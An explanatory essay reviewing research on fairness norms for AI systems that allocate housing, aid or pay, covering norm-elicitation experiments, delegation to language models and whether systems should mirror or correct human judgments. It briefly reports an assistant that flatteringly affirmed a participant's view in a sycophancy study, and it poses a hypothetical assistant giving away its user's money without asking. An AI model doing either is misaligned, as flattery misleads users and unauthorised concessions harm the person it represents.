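A model that reproduced the official score perfectly could still produce results that many people would find unfair. Moon and Guha (2026) show why with a mathematical model in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Suppose 100 households apply for housing, half from the north side of a city and half from the south. Fifteen northern households and five southern ones have high need. The city serves high-need households first and draws lots among households with the same level of need when it can't serve them all.

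| Rule and number of places | Northern households that get a place | Southern households that get a place | Northern rate compared with southern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need first, 60 places | 65% | 55% | 1.2 times |
| Need first, 10 places | 15% | 5% | 3 times |
| 70% of places for high need, 10 places | 13% | 7% | 1.9 times |

With 60 places, the city serves all 20 high-need households and has 40 places left for the other 80. With 10 places, only high-need households have a chance, and most of them live in the north. The gap between the two sides' chances of getting a place is 10 percentage points in both cases, but northern households go from slightly more likely to get one to three times as likely. Moon and Guha argue that a policymaker who looks at the gap may find it acceptable, while people waiting for housing are more likely to notice the ratio.

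Reserving fixed shares for each level of need reduces the ratio, but it gives three of the ten places to households with lower need while 13 high-need households get nothing. Someone who thinks need should come first may reasonably prefer the strict rule despite its larger ratio, because it treats equally needy households alike wherever they live.

Moon and Guha also use shelter data from a large North American city, where refugees are more likely than others to be in families. If families get priority and 5 percent of people get housing, 5.5 percent of refugees and 4.4 percent of others are housed, which makes refugees about 26 percent more likely to get housing. Giving 70 percent of places to families and 30 percent to single adults cuts this difference to 13 percent.

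A random ranking would remove such differences on average, because everyone would have the same chance of getting housing. An auditor who checked only whether groups got housing at equal rates might therefore approve a model that ranked people at random.

### Records and real use

*Street-Level AI* tested models on real cases by having them rank households from past records. It didn't observe a deployed system, and no caseworker acted on the rankings. The paper cites a 2024 news report about a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, whose use of ChatGPT in a court case led to a ban, but that case didn't involve allocating a scarce resource.

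In real use, a caseworker might see a model's ranking and be free to ignore it. She might correct the model's mistakes, but the ranking could also change her priorities. In the experiment by Kube and colleagues, about a third of people switched from favouring the more vulnerable household to favouring the one with better prospects after practising predicting outcomes. The language models did not shift in this way when they made a prediction first.

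## Whether people want AI systems to follow human fairness norms

An AI system that divides money exactly as people do might still disappoint them, because they may expect something different from a machine. Researchers therefore have to measure what people think a machine should do separately from what people do themselves.

### Paying people to guess the norm

Krupka and Weber introduced the standard method in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). Respondents read about a dictator game and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenter then picks one action at random and pays a bonus of 5 or 10 dollars to everyone whose rating matches the most common one in the session. Respondents therefore do best by giving the rating they think most others will give. In Bicchieri's terms, the method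 measures beliefs about what others think people ought to do, but not about what others actually do.

Krupka and Weber scored the ratings from −1 to 1 and compared two games with the same possible outcomes. In one, the dictator starts with 10 dollars and can give some away. In the other, both players start with 5 dollars and the dictator can give or take.

| Final amounts for dictator and recipient | Average rating when the dictator starts with 10 | Average rating when both start with 5 |
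|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| 8 and 2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

They then assumed that a dictator's utility from an action a is

$$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma N(a)$$

where V is the value of the money she ends up with, N is the action's average rating and γ (gamma) is how much she cares about the norm. Keeping 6 dollars instead of 5 costs her 0.73 points of appropriateness in the first game and 1.02 in the second, so more dictators should choose the even split when the alternative is taking. A formula based only on final payoffs, such as Fehr and Schmidt's, predicts no difference. Krupka and Weber found that the ratings predicted how a separate group of dictators behaved, and that people would give up roughly 5 dollars to act appropriately instead of inappropriately.

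The ratings don't seem to depend much on the respondent's role. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found stable norms across dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties. Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the comparison of giving and taking with 751 Americans and confirmed the main result. But about half of the people who used the original method misunderstood it at first, perhaps because they were asked for an opinion but earned the bonus by guessing others' answers. Paying for correct guesses made no significant difference. People who gave their own view distinguished more sharply between giving and taking, and their answers predicted real choices best. Huffman and colleagues warn that this simpler method may work less well on controversial questions, where people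 may give the answer that makes them look good.

### When a language model decides for someone

In January 2026, Niszczota and Antoniou reported two experiments that applied this method to language models. In the first, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated 11 ways of splitting £10 in a dictator game. Half read that Participant A chose the split, and half read that A had delegated the choice to a language model. The table shows average ratings calculated from the study's regression.

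| Amount given to the recipient | A person decides | A language model decides |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| £2 | −0.42 | −0.59 |
| £4 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| £5 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| £8 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| £10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Both groups rated the even split highest, so people did not hold the model to a different ideal. But they rated every split from £0 to £7 as less appropriate when the model made it. This gap was larger on average for splits that favoured the dictator than for splits that favoured the recipient. Niszczota and Antoniou infer that people object to ungenerous models in particular.

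That can't be the whole explanation, because the even split lost about as much as the gift of £4, and an even split isn't ungenerous. Some participants may have disliked any division by a model, and others may have disapproved of A for delegating the decision at all. The experiment had no version in which A delegated to another person, so it can't separate an objection to machines from an objection to delegation.

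In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to reject each possible offer in a $10 ultimatum game. They rated rejections about the same whether the responder was a person or a language model acting for a person. People therefore seem willing to let a model turn down an unfair offer on someone's behalf.

When a person responded to an offer from a model instead of another person, appropriateness ratings changed only for offers above half. Rejecting 8 dollars was rated inappropriate in both cases, but less so when the offer came from a model (−0.41) than from a person (−0.56). Rejecting a low offer was no more acceptable when it came from a model.

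Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a model to be stingy when the other side cannot reject its offer, or too generous with the money of the person it represents. The second conclusion is less certain, because rejecting an offer of 8 dollars doesn't protect that person; it leaves her with nothing instead of 2 dollars. Participants may instead have felt that turning down a generous person is rude, but that a machine has no feelings to hurt.

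The ratings also fit poorly with some experiments in which people made real choices. Niszczota and Antoniou cite one by Borthakur and colleagues, in which people were less likely to reject generous offers from an AI system than from a person. The two suggest that the results differ because that experiment repeated the game and measured behaviour, whereas theirs used a single round and measured norms. Both of their samples were Western, so the results may not hold in countries with other views of fairness.

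### Who should set the pay

In those games, the model represents one of the two sides, but Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, studied a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome. Participants earned tokens through a coin toss, an effort task (counting zeros) and a talent task (a puzzle from an intelligence test). They then learned how much they and a partner had earned from each, and chose whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute these earnings between them.

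More than 60 percent of participants chose the algorithm. The researchers had expected people to prefer the algorithm when a human might be biased, but giving the human information that could lead to favouritism, as they did in some groups, made no real difference. Participants who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were less likely to choose the algorithm, perhaps because they trusted a person to recognise what they had earned.

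After the money had been redistributed, however, participants were slightly more satisfied with human decisions, whatever the decision was. Whether the split followed any fairness principle mattered more. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022), summarising an earlier version of the study, reported that people accepted a split as fair if it followed a fairness principle, even one they didn't hold, but reacted very badly to splits that followed none. The University of Portsmouth's *Ruled by robots research reveals people prefer AI to make decisions* quotes Luhan's view that the right kind of AI could make decisions about pay rises and bonuses more acceptable.

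But people may accept a machine's decision for bad reasons. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), a manager evaluated workers in a video game and set their pay. When an AI manager paid workers less than they thought their skills deserved, their ratings of the pay's fairness hardly fell. When a person delivered evaluations shaped by the same AI system, fairness ratings did fall as the gap between actual and deserved pay grew. The paper suggests that people see algorithmic decisions as more objective and less intentional, and warns that this could help employers exploit workers quietly. A second AI manager, which paid even less, reduced both motivation and perceived fairness, so this tolerance has limits. The session lasted only about 40 minutes, and workers might feel differently after a year of low pay.

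A brief search found no similar survey on aid or medical care. The closest is the kidney study by Freedman and colleagues, whose respondents split almost evenly on whether a policy should consider behaviour that affects health. But some of those in favour may have been thinking of how long the kidney would last rather than blame.

### Reasons a human norm might not transfer

Suppose Rosa and Piet now work as freelancers, and a client pays them 120 dollars for a job on which Rosa packed 80 boxes and Piet packed 40. Rosa asks an AI assistant to agree on a split with Piet.

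Whatever the assistant doesn't offer Piet goes to Rosa, so it has to weigh the same claims that two people would. Rosa can justify keeping 80 dollars by pointing to her boxes, and Piet can ask for 90 because of his rent. The assistant itself has no needs and has earned nothing, so if it were keeping the money, the usual norm of an even split would make little sense, and Piet and Rosa should get everything.

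This distinction may have affected the experiment by Niszczota and Antoniou. In the dictator game, they told participants that A had delegated the task, but then said that the model would "receive £10" and listed outcomes such as "LLM A gets £6". A participant who took this literally had good reason to mark down every split in which a machine kept money. This would explain why, when the dictator was a model, participants rated the even split lower and nearly twice as many gave their top rating to handing over the full £10. Replacing "LLM gets" with "Participant A gets" would be an easy way to test this.

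The assistant also acts for someone else. Most people would admire Rosa for giving Piet an extra 30 dollars towards his rent, but an assistant that did so without asking would be giving away her money. People already have norms for human agents, who face the same problem. A lawyer who negotiates for Rosa should not give away her fee or lie to Piet about how many boxes he packed. The norm for agents is probably the one that transfers to AI assistants, and Rosa can relax it by telling the assistant that she wants Piet to make his rent.

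Finally, an AI system may apply the same rule to millions of cases. Suppose Rosa does 100 jobs like this one with different partners, of whom 60 insist on an even split and 40 on payment by the box. She earns $6,800. If one company's assistant handles every job and always splits equally, she earns $6,000, and changing partners won't help her. Switching to another company's assistant may not help either. The models Lukk tested came from seven providers and all penalised blame, so if one model marks a claimant down for drinking, another will probably do much the same.

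However, tax codes and minimum wages also apply one rule to millions of people, and a legislature can correct a mistake for all of them at once. The number of cases is a reason to choose the rule more carefully and to let people challenge it, but it doesn't determine whether Rosa should get 60 dollars or 80.

### Mirroring human judgments

Even if a human norm transfers, it may not be a good one. Suppose two tenants each ask a hardship fund for 900 dollars in rent, one because he broke his arm and couldn't work, and the other because he gambled away his wages. Western publics tend to favour people like the first tenant, and so did the models in Lukk's test. Lukk asks whether allocation systems should mirror such judgments or overcome them.

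One argument for mirroring people's fairness norms is legitimacy. The fund spends donors' money, and donors who think it rewards gambling may stop giving. A developer who removes blame from the decision also replaces the public's view with her own, although nobody elected her. The other argument is that applicants who share the norm can predict what will count and what evidence to bring, which they couldn't do if the system followed an unfamiliar theory of justice.

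Both arguments require a judgment that a system can copy. *Social Contract AI* (2023) looked for one by prompting an assistant to watch a group play the ultimatum game, infer the principle behind the group's choices and write a rule that would make other players behave in exactly the same way. This works if the group shares a principle, but if its members disagree, copying all of them at once can produce a rule that none of them holds. For example, averaging the equality, merit and need splits of the original 120 dollars gives Rosa about 57 dollars. That split follows none of the three principles, and it is the kind that Chugunova and Luhan's participants disliked most.

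An AI system that copies each user's fairness norms avoids imposing an average, but it can reinforce disagreements between users. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the assistant repeatedly told a participant who favoured the contest winner that this view was consistent and understandable. If it did the same for everyone, two officers at the hardship fund who disagreed about gambling would each feel justified in applying a different policy.

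The findings on pay also weaken the argument from legitimacy. If people accept any recognisable principle, a system can be legitimate without matching the majority's view. And if workers accept low pay because a machine set it, a lack of complaints doesn't show that the pay was fair.

### Correcting them

The first argument for correcting human judgments, rather than copying them, is that some are prejudiced. People also favour claimants from their own group, and hardly anyone who wants AI systems to copy the public's view of gambling would want them to copy its preference for applicants of the same race. So even supporters of copying have to decide which judgments should be copied, and they need a better reason than that people make them. Blame may be prejudiced too, since people may condemn a drinker more harshly than someone who lost as much money on a foolish investment.

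People's judgments are also inconsistent, as Dickerson and colleagues and Hosseini and colleagues both note about kidney allocation. A system that faithfully copied these judgments would be inconsistent too, for example giving the same gambler 400 dollars one day and 700 another.

Correcting inconsistency is much easier to defend than correcting values. The officer who gave two gamblers different amounts would probably agree that she had made a mistake. An officer who thinks gamblers should get less has not made that kind of mistake, so overruling her requires an argument about justice, and there are serious arguments on both sides. A gambler had more control over his situation than someone who broke his arm, but addiction reduces that control, and his children will lose their home whatever the cause.

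Attempts at correction can also fail without anyone noticing. Lukk cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models expressed positive attitudes about African Americans when race was mentioned openly, but highly negative ones when only dialect revealed it. Training on human feedback seemed to widen the gap. Similarly, a model trained to say that gamblers deserve equal help could still give them less money when the only sign of gambling is a line in a bank statement.

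### Stating the rule openly

The hardship fund could instead set the rule itself and publish it. It might ignore the cause of the debt, or it might pay gamblers in full if they have started treatment and half if they haven't. The system would then apply the published rule, and auditors could check whether its decisions followed the rule.

This has some of the advantages of both other positions. Applicants know in advance what counts, the rule removes most of the inconsistency, and people who think it unjust know whom to blame and what to change. It also fits the finding that people tolerate principles they don't share. The fund can still consult the public, but it should ask which principles people want a public system to follow, rather than which they prefer personally. Someone may well refuse to lend money to a gambler herself and still want a public system to ignore the cause of his debt.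 *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asked people which of two sets of written principles they preferred personally, and separately which they preferred for governing AI across the American population.

A fund could publish a rule that is unfair or even cruel. People may also approve of a rule until they see what it does. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) cites evidence that people prefer different principles when they consider concrete examples than when they consider abstract statements. So the fund should show people real cases along with the rule, such as the gambler with two children who misses his payment by a week.

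If the rule says applicants must have made "reasonable efforts" to avoid debt, the model has to decide what is reasonable, and it will draw on the human habits it learned in training. A rule that lists the relevant facts leaves less room for those habits, but it will handle some unusual cases badly, so the fund would still need a person to hear appeals.

To learn whether people think the new system is an improvement, the fund could borrow a design from *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025). That study asked people how fair hiring or bail decisions were in their country, then asked again while they imagined that an algorithm had been introduced. Applicants to the fund would compare the published rule with the officers who decide now, who may never have disclosed how much they deduct for gambling.
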